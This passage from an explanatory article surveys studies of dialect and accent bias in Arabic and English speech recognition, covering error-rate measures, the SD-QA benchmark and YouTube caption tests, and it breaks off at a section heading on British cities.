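# Dialect bias in speech recognition for Arabic and English: what studies found and what they share

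## How speech recognition is scored, and what a dialect is in Arabic and English

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. Speech recognisers caption videos, take dictation and turn spoken requests into phone commands. Since the 2010s, researchers have measured how much more often recognisers make errors with some varieties of a language than with others ("variety" is the neutral word for any form of a language, standard or not). A consistent difference that neither the quality nor the content of the recordings explains is dialect bias. Researchers have run a series of these tests in both English and Arabic, but "dialect" covers rather different things in the two languages, and an error rate does not mean quite the same thing in each.

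### What a recogniser does, and what it learns from

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a typical design for a speech recogniser. The software cuts the sound into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, one every 10 milliseconds, and measures how much energy each window has at different frequencies. One neural network, the encoder, condenses these measurements. Another, the decoder, produces the text one letter or word fragment at a time, computing at each step which is most likely given the audio and the text so far. OpenAI's Whisper, which many dialect tests include, works this way.

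A decoder's reliance on earlier text matters for dialect because the decoder learns vocabulary and word order from its training transcripts, and its output can drift towards phrasing that was common there. Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues (2026) brought 31 Arabic speech datasets into one format under the name Arab Voices. They point out that developers often train on Arabic as if it were a single language, which can favour formal wording even when the speaker used a dialect.

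Speech recognisers are trained mainly on recordings paired with transcripts. Whisper's second version was trained on 680,000 hours of speech, most of it English, with 118,000 hours spread across 96 other languages. Collections of that size come largely from the web, and developers have to filter them because some of the transcripts are the output of older recognisers. Models can also learn from recordings without transcripts. HuBERT does this by predicting hidden stretches of audio from the sound around them, and developers then need only a smaller transcribed set to train it to produce letters. A language model trained only on text can also help by re-ranking a recogniser's candidate transcripts by how plausible the wording is.

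A variety that people speak every day but seldom write has few transcripts and little text. In the datasets that Sullivan and colleagues collected, formal Arabic has about 3,950 hours of transcribed training audio, the Levantine dialects have about 23 hours, and the Yemeni dialects have 1.5 hours.

### Error rates and gaps

To score a recogniser, researchers need a reference transcript, a human transcript of the same recording that they treat as correct. A program aligns the two texts and finds the smallest number of word changes that turns one into the other. The word error rate (WER) is that number divided by the length of the reference:

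WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate (WER) is (S + D + I) / N, where S counts substituted words, D deleted words, I inserted words, and N the words in the reference transcript. A lower WER is better. Suppose someone says "she left the keys on the kitchen table" and the recogniser returns "she left keys on the chicken table top". It has dropped "the", replaced "kitchen" with "chicken" and added "top". The reference has eight words, so the WER is 3/8, or 37.5%.

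Jurafsky and Martin give a harder example from a telephone call, in which a speaker mentions leaving the portable phone upstairs and the system outputs "i love to portable form of stores last night". The output has six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion against 13 reference words, which gives a WER of 76.9%. WER counts every word equally, so an error on "a" adds as much as an error on "Tuesday". Most researchers would like a measure that gives content words more weight, but they have not agreed on one that suits every use.

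WER can exceed 100% because the number of reference words (N) is fixed while the number of insertions has no limit. If the speaker says "come here" and the output is "can I hear you", there are two substitutions and two insertions against two reference words, which makes 200%. Sullivan and colleagues got scores above 200% from Whisper on some Arabic dialects, apparently because it failed to stop generating text. Mismatched alphabets can have a similar effect. *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) reports a test in which the reference was in Latin letters and the output in Arabic letters, so no word could match. There were 8,054 substitutions, 1,709 deletions and 1,142 insertions against 9,763 reference words, which gives a WER of 111.7%. That figure results from the scoring set-up and doesn't show how well the system recognised Kurdish.

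The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation with characters instead of words. Normalisation applies rules to both texts before scoring to remove differences in spelling and punctuation. An example in *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (Thennal, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024) shows why both exist. It compares "The colour drained from his face; he immediately apologised" with a version that has American spellings and a full stop instead of the semicolon. Four of the nine words differ, counting the punctuation and the new capital letter, so the WER is 44.4%, while the CER is 6.7%. A three-word Arabic sentence written in two spellings has a WER of 100% and a CER of 40%.

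For English, ready-made normalisation rules deal with most of this. They delete bracketed comments and fillers such as "um", treat "I'm" and "I am" as the same, write numbers in one form and unify British and American spelling. Thennal and colleagues observe that such rules are specific to each language, and that researchers working across many languages often simplify or omit them, which skews the scores.

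The researchers also had twenty raters per language score the output of four recognisers on 50 read sentences, then checked how well each error rate reproduced the raters' rankings. CER did better than WER in both English (a rank correlation of 0.75 against 0.70) and Arabic (0.46 against 0.41). The correlations differed more between languages than between measures. This may be partly because the Arabic raters agreed less with one another, but it suggests that a difference of a few points in WER is weaker evidence of a difference people would notice in Arabic than in English.

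The absolute gap between two groups of speakers is one group's error rate minus the other's, in percentage points. The error ratio is one rate divided by the other. Rates of 5% and 15% give a gap of 10 points and a ratio of 3, while rates of 40% and 50% give the same gap but a ratio of 1.25. Because error rates on Arabic dialects tend to be high, the choice of measure can determine whether Arabic or English looks more unequal.

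Studies measure the gap between groups in different ways. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference in WER points between a standard accent and the worst-scoring accent in each dataset. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) describes another common method, which expresses each group's error as a percentage above or below the dataset average and defines the "WER gap" as the distance between the best and worst groups. If the standard accent has a WER of 5%, the worst-scoring accent has 15%, and the dataset average is 10%, the gap is 10 by the first method and 100 by the second. Studies can also differ in their averaging rules and statistical tests.

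### Arabic: one formal language, many spoken ones

Arabic is the standard example of diglossia, a term the linguist Charles Ferguson introduced in 1959 for a community's use of two varieties of one language for separate purposes. *Digital diglossia* (Al Hussen and Shormani, 2026) describes a "high" variety, which people learn at school and use in education, religion, administration and literature, and a "low" variety, which they acquire at home as children and use with family and in everyday talk. In Arabic the high variety is Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the language of news broadcasts, parliaments and textbooks. *Connecting Arabs*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that no Arab speaks MSA as a native language and that some 400 million people use a dialect in daily life.

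The line between MSA and dialect is less sharp than Ferguson's model implies, and later linguists prefer to describe a continuum. *A Survey of Code-switched Arabic NLP* (Hamed, Sabty and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme with five levels, from perfect MSA through mixtures to pure dialect. A speaker can move between levels within a conversation, so a dataset's label, such as "MSA" or "Egyptian", is sometimes only an average. Dialects are also written. Al Hussen and Shormani sorted 10,000 public posts from X and Facebook by variety and subject, and found that the choice of variety was associated with the subject, more strongly on Facebook (0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on X (0.35). Dialect text on the web is therefore spread unevenly across topics.

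Linguists commonly divide Arabic dialects into a western (Maghrebi) and an eastern (Mashriqi) family. *Context-Aware Dialectal Arabic Machine Translation with Interactive Region and Register Selection* (2026) attributes much of the dialects' divergence to contact with other languages: English in Gulf cities, Turkish and various European languages in the Levant, and both Berber and Romance languages in the Maghreb. Speakers generally understand dialects in their own family better than those in the other. The table uses the finer groups found in speech research. Its countries and subdivisions follow Sullivan and colleagues, and its sample words, roughly romanised, come from *Tarab* (2026), a collection of lyrics and poetry.

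| Group | Where people speak it | Subdivisions in speech datasets | Everyday words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | Egypt | none | *leh* "why" |
| Levantine | Jordan, Lebanon, Palestine, Syria | none | *shu* "what", *hek* "like this" |
| Gulf | Kuwait, Qatar, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Gulf proper; Najdi and Hijazi in Saudi Arabia | *wenak* "where are you" |
| Iraqi | Iraq | Mesopotamian, North Mesopotamian | *shlon* "how" |
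| Maghrebi | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya, Mauritania | one per country, with Hassaniya for Mauritania | *ʿlash* "why", *bghit* "I want" |
| Yemeni | Yemen | Sanaani, Ta'izzi-Adeni | |
| Sudanese | Sudan | none | *khalas* "enough" |

Some datasets label dialects by country, others by region or international language code, so speakers labeled "Gulf" in one study may be labeled "Saudi Arabia" in another.

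*Connecting Arabs* uses the word "tomato" to show how far apart the dialects are in each language. English has one word for it with two pronunciations, which differ by 16.7%. Arabic dialects have ten different words, with an average difference of 67% in their characters, and 15 pronunciations.

The dialects also have no official spelling. *CODA*, a set of spelling guidelines that computational linguists wrote for their own use, attributes this to the lack of dialect academies and of a large body of edited dialect literature that follows a common standard. The phrase "as I told you" has more than 20 written forms. When four native speakers transcribed the same Egyptian recordings, they disagreed on 15% of the words, and for Moroccan recordings the figure was 40%. *Connecting Arabs* treats these percentages as the WER that even a perfect recogniser could get against a single transcript, which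 is why the organisers of two contests on these dialects scored against several transcripts. Even formal Arabic, which has spelling rules, is harder to transcribe than English. Human transcribers make errors on about 10% of words in Arabic broadcast news, against 5.8% for English, partly because Arabic writing usually leaves out the short vowels.

Speakers also mix languages, which linguists call code-switching. Hamed and colleagues list studies of Arabic–English mixing in Egypt, Jordan, Palestine, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, and of mixing with both French and English in Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia and Lebanon. Moroccan Arabic also borrows extensively from French and Amazigh (Berber), according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research* (2026). Speakers can even switch within a word, as when an Egyptian puts the Arabic prefix for "we" on the English verb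 "evaluate". In one eight-hour set of recordings from United Nations meetings in 2019, more than two and a half hours contained Arabic and English within the same sentence. Code-switching creates the same scoring problem as in the Kurdish test, because a transcriber may write a foreign word in Latin letters while the recogniser writes it in Arabic letters, or the reverse.

### English: a shared standard, and accents that are not dialects

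English has one written standard that nearly all literate speakers share, with small differences such as "colour" and "color". Its varieties include the regional ones of Britain, North America and elsewhere, ethnic varieties, and the English of second-language speakers. African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans speak, is an ethnic variety with its own rules of pronunciation and grammar. A transcriber can spell almost every word of an AAE or Scottish speaker in the standard way. Two careful transcripts of an English recording will therefore agree far more often than two of a Moroccan Arabic one, and more of the measured error in English will come from the recogniser's own mistakes.

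The linguist Peter Trudgill writes in *Standard English* that Standard English is one variety of the language, although people often take it for the language itself. He adds that it has nothing to do with pronunciation, so someone can lecture in fully standard grammar with a Norfolk accent. He estimates that perhaps 9 to 12% of people in Britain speak Standard English with some regional accent. Received Pronunciation, the prestige British accent, marks social class and has no home region.

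An accent differs only in pronunciation, while a dialect also differs in words and grammar. Most of the English tests depend on this distinction, and a test's design determines which differences it can detect. In some English datasets, many people read the same passage aloud, so only accent varies. In recordings of free conversation, words and grammar can vary too. Reading aloud also removes differences in words and grammar in Arabic, where the effect is larger. A Moroccan and an Iraqi reading a news text are both reading MSA, each with a regional accent, and neither is speaking a dialect.

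A comparison also needs a reference group. Metzger and colleagues use Mainstream US English, the prestige American variety, and for a British dataset they use Standard Southern British English. Most English benchmarks centre on Mainstream US English, sometimes because of how their makers built them. LibriSpeech, a large set of audiobook recordings, has an easier part called "clean" and a harder part called "other". Its compilers ran an existing recogniser on all the speakers and put those with lower error rates in "clean". The accents in that part are closer to US English.

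### When a gap is dialect bias

A gap in error rates between two groups of speakers establishes dialect bias only if it recurs across speakers and recordings and other explanations have been ruled out. The largest of these is probably the manner of speaking, since people speak more slowly and clearly when they read aloud or talk to a machine than when they talk to each other. Jurafsky and Martin give rough error rates for leading systems around 2023 and 2024 of 1.4% for clean audiobooks, 5.8% for telephone calls between strangers, and 11% for calls between family members. Noise and distance from the microphone add to the errors, and the rate reaches 25.5% for dinner party conversation recorded from across the room. The same list gives 16.2% for interviews with African American speakers. Much of the gap of almost 15 points between these interviews and the audiobooks could come from the difference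 between an interview and a read text. A fair comparison needs interviews with speakers of another variety under similar conditions.

Speaking style can also change the size of the gap. Metzger and colleagues found that some of the newest systems had a gap of about 10 points on simple scripted sentences and about 20 on unscripted speech.

The make-up of the groups can also distort a comparison. Herron and colleagues discuss a dataset in which men had twice the WER of women but were also far more likely to be African American, so at least part of the apparent gender gap was probably due to race or dialect. Similarly, a difference between dialect groups in age or in the share of people with a speech disorder can look like a dialect gap. With few speakers, one unusual voice can move a group's average. Herron and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 35 speakers in each group to detect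 a difference of 10 points under typical conditions.

Topic and wording are harder to control for. If one group talks about football and another about tax law, the difference in vocabulary can produce a gap in scores that has nothing to do with dialect. Giving everyone the same text removes that difference, but Herron and colleagues point out that if groups normally use different words and grammar, such a test will misjudge the bias they meet, and that it suits only researchers who want to isolate the effect of the voice. A shared text in English removes everything about the dialect except accent, and in Arabic, where the text is nearly always in MSA, it removes the variety people speak at home.

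## SD-QA: a benchmark with seven Arabic and eleven English varieties

For *SD-QA*, Faisal, Keshava and colleagues (2021) gave the same written questions to speakers in every region. To combine a shared text with the varieties Arabic speakers use at home, they asked those speakers to record the questions in their local variety, rephrasing where they saw fit. The benchmark contains spoken questions in five languages (Arabic, Bengali, English, Kiswahili and Korean) and 24 varieties. Few other tests use the same design for both Arabic and English.

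### The recordings

SD-QA stands for "spoken dialectal question answering". Its questions come from TyDi QA, a collection of written questions and Wikipedia passages used to test whether software can find answers in a text. Subcontractors recruited native speakers who had grown up in a region and still lived there, and paid them at least $15 an hour to record up to 300 questions each. Faisal and colleagues report 255 speakers and more than 68,000 recordings, although their counts for each variety add up to only about 51,000.

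The Arabic recordings come from Algeria, Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and Tunisia. The English ones come from Australia, Ireland, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Scotland, South Africa, the south-eastern United States, northern India and southern India. Every variety of a language has the same questions, so differences in results between varieties cannot come from the topic or, in English, from the wording.

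Faisal and colleagues divided the questions into a development set, for experiments, and a test set, for final scores. Each Arabic variety has 708 development questions and 1,380 test questions, and each English variety has about 1,000 in each set. No speaker appears in both sets, so the two sets measure the same varieties separately. This is a valuable check because the groups are small. Each Arabic variety has three or four speakers in the development set and six to eight in the test set, and each English variety has four to six in each. Herron and colleagues estimate that about 35 speakers are needed to detect a 10-point difference.

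Faisal and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the design. Where people live is only a rough guide to their accent. The quality checks covered the content of the recordings but not the accents. The speakers also read the questions from a text instead of making up their own.

### English: general and localised models

Faisal and colleagues transcribed the recordings with Google's speech-to-text service, which offered separate models for many countries. For English, they compared a "general" set-up, which used the US English model for all speakers, with a "localised" one, which used the model Google advertised for each variety, such as the Australian model for Australian speakers. They had no access to Google's training data, so they could not confirm how much each model was tuned to its variety.

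On the development set the average WER was 12.17% with the general model and 11.35% with the localised ones. The test set gave somewhat lower rates:

| English variety | General model (WER, %) | Localised model (WER, %) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Southeast | 5.25 | same model | |
| Philippines | 8.32 | 8.95 | +0.63 |
| South Africa | 8.57 | 7.56 | −1.01 |
| New Zealand | 8.79 | 7.27 | −1.52 |
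| Ireland | 9.25 | 8.91 | −0.34 |
| North India | 10.13 | 13.29 | +3.16 |
| Australia | 10.43 | 8.54 | −1.89 |
| Scotland | 11.35 | 8.14 | −3.21 |
| South India | 11.65 | 16.48 | +4.83 |
| Kenya | 12.81 | 10.24 | −2.57 |
| Nigeria | 15.35 | 11.61 | −3.74 |
| Average | 10.17 | 9.66 | −0.51 |

With the general model, Nigerian speakers had nearly three times the error rate of US speakers, a gap of about 10 percentage points. Localised models helped seven of the ten varieties outside the United States, including New Zealand and Kenyan English, but clearly increased errors for both groups of Indian speakers. On the development set, which had different speakers, the error rate also rose, from 14.25% to 17.27% for South India and from 13.96% to 17.34% for North India. An Indian user who chose the Indian setting in 2021 would probably have got more errors than one who left the service on US English.

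Faisal and colleagues also calculated an average that weights each variety by its number of speakers. On the development set, this was 12.29% for the general model and 12.26% for the localised ones, so nearly all the gain from localisation disappeared. Indian speakers make up more than a quarter of the population in that calculation, and their losses offset the gains of smaller groups such as New Zealanders and Scots.

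One development-set figure in an earlier version of *SD-QA* looks wrong. The main results table gives New Zealand speakers an error rate of 14.62% with the general model and 8.69% with the localised model, a gain of about six points. But in the paper's breakdown by gender, the New Zealand recordings average 9.4% and the Nigerian ones 14.6%, so some columns in the main table are probably misaligned. If so, New Zealand's gain on the development set is less than one point, which fits the 1.5-point gain on the test set much better.

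The breakdown by gender also shows how much a few speakers can affect the results. Among the North Indian development recordings, the general model had a WER of 8.55% for the one woman and 15.82% for the three men. This seven-point gap is larger than most of the differences between varieties in the table.

### Arabic: high error rates in an unstable order

Google had no general Arabic model, so Faisal and colleagues used the localised model for each country. The average WER was 36.36% on the development set and 38.68% on the test set, three to four times the English rates.

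| Arabic variety | Development set (WER, %) | Rank | Test set (WER, %) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | 35.61 | 1 | 38.70 | 5 |
| Morocco | 35.82 | 2 | 39.09 | 6 |
| Egypt | 35.87 | 3 | 40.40 | 7 |
| Jordan | 36.05 | 4 | 38.55 | 4 |
| Bahrain | 36.29 | 5 | 37.93 | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 36.50 | 6 | 38.24 | 3 |
| Algeria | 38.41 | 7 | 37.84 | 1 |

Faisal and colleagues describe Algerian Arabic as particularly challenging because it has the highest error rate on the development set, but it has the lowest on the test set. The three varieties with the lowest rates on the development set have the highest on the test set, and the whole order is nearly reversed. The rank correlation between the development and test orders, which is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, is −0.82 for Arabic and 0.93 for English with localised models.

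The order of the English varieties therefore reflects lasting differences between them, or at least in how Google's models handled them. The Arabic order does not, because the best and worst varieties are less than three points apart on either set, and a different handful of speakers is enough to change the order. The gap between Arabic and English is much larger, at 25 to 29 points.

### What the MSA questions do to the test

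In the Arabic table, Google's models seem to have performed almost equally well for Moroccans and Bahrainis, but the way the recordings were made may explain this. The TyDi QA questions are in MSA, and Arabic speakers read each one before recording it. They were allowed to rephrase the questions but didn't have to, so they may well have repeated most of the formal wording. Faisal and colleagues suspect that the MSA wording influenced speakers to varying degrees, although they offer this to explain a different result, about question answering.

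If most speakers kept close to the written question, the test mainly compares regional accents in MSA. If many speakers rephrased it, a recogniser that correctly transcribed a Tunisian's own wording would get an error for every changed word when scored against the original MSA question. The published scores do not separate these two effects, and either one weakens the Arabic part as a measure of dialect bias.

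Vocabulary matters a good deal in other data. Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023), in *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, tested recognisers on 33 dialects of seven languages, including eight Arabic dialects recorded in telephone conversations. They compared each dialect's error rate with its similarity to the standard or best-served variety, and with the wealth and size of its population. For multilingual recognisers, the loss in accuracy correlated most strongly with similarity in vocabulary (−0.70, so closer dialects lost less), followed by similarity in vowel sounds (−0.49). For recognisers built for a single language, the two correlations were about equal, at −0.57 and −0.63. A test that starts from MSA sentences reduces the differences in vocabulary but leaves those in vowel sounds.

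Spelling adds more uncertainty. In *What Is in a WER?*, Hamed (2026) scored Whisper on Sudanese Arabic with and without rules that standardize a few variable Arabic letters and how writers attach the word for "and". For models without any Sudanese training, the rules alone lowered WER by 4.9 to 7.1 points, about twice the range across SD-QA's seven Arabic varieties. Spelling could therefore explain part of the gap between Arabic and English, and all of a small difference between two Arabic countries.

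The gap between the two languages reflects the amount of training data, the spelling problem and the quality of Google's Arabic models in 2021, not dialect bias. Recognisers have improved since then. *Zero-Shot Context-Aware ASR for Diverse Arabic Varieties* (2025) reports a WER of about 16% for Whisper large-v3 on two MSA test sets. The recordings are different, so the comparison is rough, but a rate of 36 to 39% on questions written in MSA now looks high. Dialect is still much harder. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of eleven current dictation systems, none got below 48.8% on Emirati Arabic.

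For English the design works better, as a test of accent alone, although differences between the speakers' microphones may also affect the scores.

### A score for unfairness

Faisal and colleagues wanted a single number for how unequally a recogniser serves its users. The simplest candidates are the difference between the best and worst variety and the standard deviation. They also used the generalised entropy index, an inequality measure from economics that Till Speicher and colleagues had adapted to algorithms in 2018. Each recording *i* has a benefit *bᵢ*, which for speech recognition is 1 − WER. With *n* recordings and a mean benefit *μ*, the index is

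E = 1 / (n α (α − 1)) × Σ [(bᵢ / μ)^α − 1]

The parameter α sets how strongly the index responds to benefits far above the mean. Faisal and colleagues chose α = 2, which simplifies the formula to

E = 1 / (2n) × Σ [(bᵢ / μ)² − 1]

The index equals half the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It is 0 when every recording has the same WER and grows as the results spread out.

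Its main advantage is that it splits exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between them. In an invented example, two groups have two recordings each. Group A has WERs of 0% and 20%, so its benefits are 1.0 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.9. Group B has WERs of 20% and 60%, so its benefits are 0.8 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.6. The overall mean is 0.75.

- **Total.** The four benefits divided by 0.75 are 1.333, 1.067, 1.067 and 0.533. Their squares add up to 4.338. Subtracting 4 and dividing by 8 gives 0.042.
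- **Between groups.** Each recording takes its group's mean in place of its own benefit. The ratios are 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2 for group A and 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8 for group B. Group A contributes ¼ × (1.44 − 1) = 0.11 and group B contributes ¼ × (0.64 − 1) = −0.09, which makes 0.02.
- **Within groups.** The remainder is 0.022, and most of it comes from group B, whose two recordings differ more.

The two groups have average WERs of 10% and 40%, yet the difference between them accounts for less than half of the index.

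On the development set, SD-QA's index is 0.02456 for English with the general model, 0.02282 for English with localised models, and 0.07701 for Arabic. (The text of the published paper's appendix gives much smaller English figures, which do not match its tables.) Arabic thus looks about three times as unfair as English. Almost all the measured inequality is between recordings of the same variety. Differences between varieties account for 0.00013 of the Arabic index, less than 0.2%, and 0.00031 of the English index with the general model, a little over 1%.

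Some of that comes from how the scores are calculated. The questions are short, about seven words in a later English selection from SD-QA, so one wrong word raises a recording's WER by about 14 points. The index also divides by the mean benefit, which is about 0.64 for Arabic and 0.88 for English, so the same spread in points produces a higher score for Arabic, which has more errors.

The split also changes the conclusion about localised models. Faisal and colleagues conclude that these are slightly fairer than the general model because their total is lower. But the between-variety terms, which are more relevant to dialect bias, add up to about 0.0003 for the general model and 0.0007 for the localised ones in the earlier version of the paper. The localised models made results more even from recording to recording but roughly doubled the differences between varieties, mainly because Indian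 speakers fell further behind.

### From transcription errors to wrong answers

SD-QA also tests whether recognition errors affect the answers a user gets. Faisal and colleagues passed each transcript to a question-answering system built on multilingual BERT, a language model from Google. The system had to choose the passage that contains the answer and mark the shortest stretch of text that answers the question. Each task is scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. For comparison, they also ran the system on the original written questions, which served as perfect transcripts.

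| Test set | Written question (F1) | Transcript (F1) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, choosing the passage | 58.7 | 55.6 | 3.1 |
| Arabic, choosing the passage | 79.9 | 77.2 | 2.7 |
| English, marking the answer | 37.0 | 33.5 | 3.5 |
| Arabic, marking the answer | 66.4 | 62.0 | 4.4 |

The English transcripts in the table come from the localised models. Arabic had four times the WER of English, but question-answering performance fell by about as much in both languages. Many of the Arabic errors must have left the question usable, as a different spelling or word ending often does.

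Within English, the varieties with higher WER also tended to have worse answers. The rank correlation between WER and answer score was −0.92 for choosing the passage and −0.81 for marking the answer. The correlation was weaker for Arabic, at −0.29 and −0.25. On the development set, for example, the Algerian variety had the highest WER of the seven but also the best score for marking answers, 51.3, the same score the system achieved with the written questions.

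Faisal and colleagues attribute the weak Arabic correlation to the MSA questions, which may have affected speakers of some dialects more than others. A simpler explanation, compatible with theirs, is that the seven varieties' error rates lie within three points of each other, which leaves very little variation to correlate with answer quality. The English correlation of −0.92 is also less firm than it appears. Faisal and colleagues found no significant link between WER and answer quality when they fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between languages and regions.

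More recently, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, tested a range of recognisers on banking questions spoken in different British accents. They measured how often the assistant behind the recogniser passed the right request to the bank's software. Word error rate (WER) predicted this very well overall (a correlation of −0.93) but, as in the earlier work, could miss failures on particular tasks.

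### Newer models on the same questions

Since 2024 researchers have mostly used SD-QA to test voice assistants, scoring the answers instead of the transcripts. They also leave out the Wikipedia passages, so the assistant has to answer from what it learned in training. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) uses 553 English questions that at least one of three leading language models could answer without the passages. On the US recordings, a pipeline of Whisper and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 91.0% correctly, compared with 94.4% when it received the questions as text. GPT-4o-Audio, which processes the audio directly, answered 89.9% correctly. The open assistants tested did about equally well with US, British and Australian speakers, and clearly worse with Indian and Philippine ones. The drop was smaller when synthetic voices imitated the accents, so a test with synthetic speech would have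 understated the problem.

Held, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data*, tested their assistant DiVA on 494 of the English questions. They trained it on recordings of volunteers from around the world reading text aloud. It outscored three other open models by at least five points on every accent. Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AuRA*, used a set of the same size to compare their system with five others. The scores are percentages on an automatic measure of whether an answer is correct.

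| System | US speakers | Lowest variety | Highest variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, then a text model | 45.85 | 22.65 (Kenya) | 46.90 (Australia) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 37.32 | 33.57 (Nigeria) | 37.95 (New Zealand) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.63 | 42.63 (United States) | 43.71 (Australia) |
| BLSP | 38.46 | 35.13 (Kenya) | 39.95 (Australia) |
| DiVA | 47.98 | 43.81 (Kenya) | 48.23 (Australia) |
| AuRA | 49.04 | 48.47 (Ireland) | 49.21 (Kenya) |

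Excluding the Kenyan result in the first row, the gap between the best and worst accent is four to five points for four of the systems and about one point for Qwen2.5-Omni and AuRA. With 494 questions, one point is about five answers, so these two systems show no measurable accent gap. This is a change from 2021, but the outcome here is correct answers rather than word recognition, and an assistant can mishear a word and still answer correctly. All six systems got about half the questions or more wrong, whatever the accent.

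The Kenyan score of 22.65 seems more likely to reflect a fault in processing that batch of recordings than an effect of accent. The pipeline scored at least 41.96 on every other variety, and DiVA, which uses the same Whisper encoder, scored 43.81 on Kenyan speakers. Cheng and colleagues do not explain the figure. Such faults do occur in speech research. Hamed found that in one widely used copy of a Sudanese Arabic dataset, only 85 of 3,547 recordings were paired with the right transcript.

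All three evaluations use only the English recordings, so none of them updates the 2021 Arabic results. In its survey of similar benchmarks, *VākQA* (2026) lists SpokenNativQA, a newer collection of natural questions in Arabic and English that people recorded themselves.

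## Regional English: YouTube captions, British cities and Appalachia

SD-QA showed that Google's recognisers handled some English accents worse than others in 2021, but Faisal and colleagues did not trace the errors to particular sounds. Other studies have looked more closely at regional English. The first measured gaps in accuracy between regions, and more recent ones try to explain them, often by examining single vowels.

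### YouTube captions in 2017

*Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017) used speech from "accent tag" videos, in which people say where they come from and read out a list of words that vary between dialects. Tatman searched YouTube for "accent tag" or "accent challenge" with the name of a region, kept only videos with automatic captions, and chose eight men and eight women from each of five regions (80 speakers). A phonetically trained listener checked the captions by hand.

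The error rates are much higher than those for ordinary speech because the word list makes this a hard test. The makers of the tag picked its 62 entries, such as "caramel", "lawyer", "pecan" and "route", because people pronounce them differently. The words also come one at a time, so the software cannot use a sentence to guess an unclear one. Several are American names, such as "Oregon" and "Cool Whip", which a Scottish speaker has less reason to say.

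Tatman showed the rates for each region only in charts. Jimenez and Kern (2026), in *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, give them as numbers:

| Region | Women (WER, %) | Men (WER, %) | Women minus men (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 38 | 30 | +8 |
| New England | 49 | 37 | +12 |
| New Zealand | 60 | 27 | +33 |
| Georgia | 56 | 37 | +19 |
| Scotland | 52 | 55 | −3 |
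| All regions | 51 | 37 | +14 |

Tatman fitted a regression that accounted for differences between speakers and between upload years. Scottish speakers had reliably higher error rates than Americans or New Zealanders, and women had higher rates than men. The paper describes the gender difference as largest in New Zealand and New England, but Georgia is second in the table, so one of the copied figures may be wrong.

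Most of the Scottish gap comes from eight men. Scottish men had a WER of 55%, compared with 27% to 37% for men from the other regions. Scottish women, at 52%, were only about a point above the average for women elsewhere. New Zealand had the lowest rate in the table for men and the highest for women. In groups of eight, differences in microphones, rooms and individual voices could produce gaps this large.

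Tatman tested whether the gender gap could arise because software has more trouble with high voices. A woman with a standard American accent read the list into a headset microphone in a quiet room, and Tatman made seven versions of the recording by shifting its pitch up and down by as much as 60 hertz. YouTube made nine errors in 434 words across all versions, with no effect of pitch. (The paper gives the rate as .002, but nine errors in 434 words is about 2%.) This is weak evidence about pitch, because there were hardly any errors to compare. Californians in the main sample, who read the same list in their own videos, had an average WER of 34%, so careful speech, a decent recording or newer software can apparently remove most of the errors on this task.

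Tatman suspects that the training data caused the difference between dialects. New Zealand has about four-fifths of Scotland's population and nearly the same income per head, so market size and wealth don't explain why the captions were less accurate for Scots. Tatman had no access to YouTube's training data but points to imbalances in well-known speech collections, such as TIMIT, where about 69% of the speech comes from men.

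SD-QA partly confirms the Scottish result. Google's US model again recognised Scottish speakers less accurately than New Zealanders, though the localised models nearly closed the gap.

### A second test, and no gender gap

Tatman and Kasten (2017), in *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy*, tested YouTube's captions again, together with Microsoft's Bing Speech, on four American dialects. Unlike the earlier study, this one found no reliable difference between men and women in either system. YouTube's error rates did differ between dialects and between races, and were lowest on average for "General American" and white speakers. Bing's differences were too small or too uneven to be statistically reliable.

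*Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?*, a review of the field by Ngueajio and Washington (2022), describes the sample as 39 people reading a short passage called "Comma Gets a Cure": 11 from Alabama, 8 from California, 8 from Michigan and 12 speakers of General American, who were voice professionals. Trained speakers reading a script are easy to transcribe whatever their accent, so the study cannot separate the effects of accent and delivery on the low error rate for General American.

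Tatman and Kasten also used an unusual scoring method. According to Ngueajio and Washington's review, they counted only the errors that were not deletions and divided them by the number of words the system had transcribed. If a passage has 100 words and the software returns 60, 6 of them wrong, the standard WER is 46%, from 40 deletions and 6 substitutions, while this method gives 10%. A system that skips words it can't recognize would score very well, and if it skips more words for some accents, the measure hides part of the dialect gap. The review does make a mistake about Tatman's first study, listing New Zealand among the two worst regions when Tatman had it second best. But its description of the scoring is specific, and it means that these error rates are not comparable with standard ones.

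Most later work on English has found either no gender gap or higher error rates for men. *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English* (Serditova and Tang, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis in which Jahan and colleagues tested twenty recognisers on four English datasets. Gender did not predict the error rate for most of the recognisers, and where there was a gap, men usually had the higher error rate. The 14-point gap between women and men in 2017 now looks like a product of that sample, those recordings or YouTube's software at the time.

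### Nine cities in Britain and Ireland
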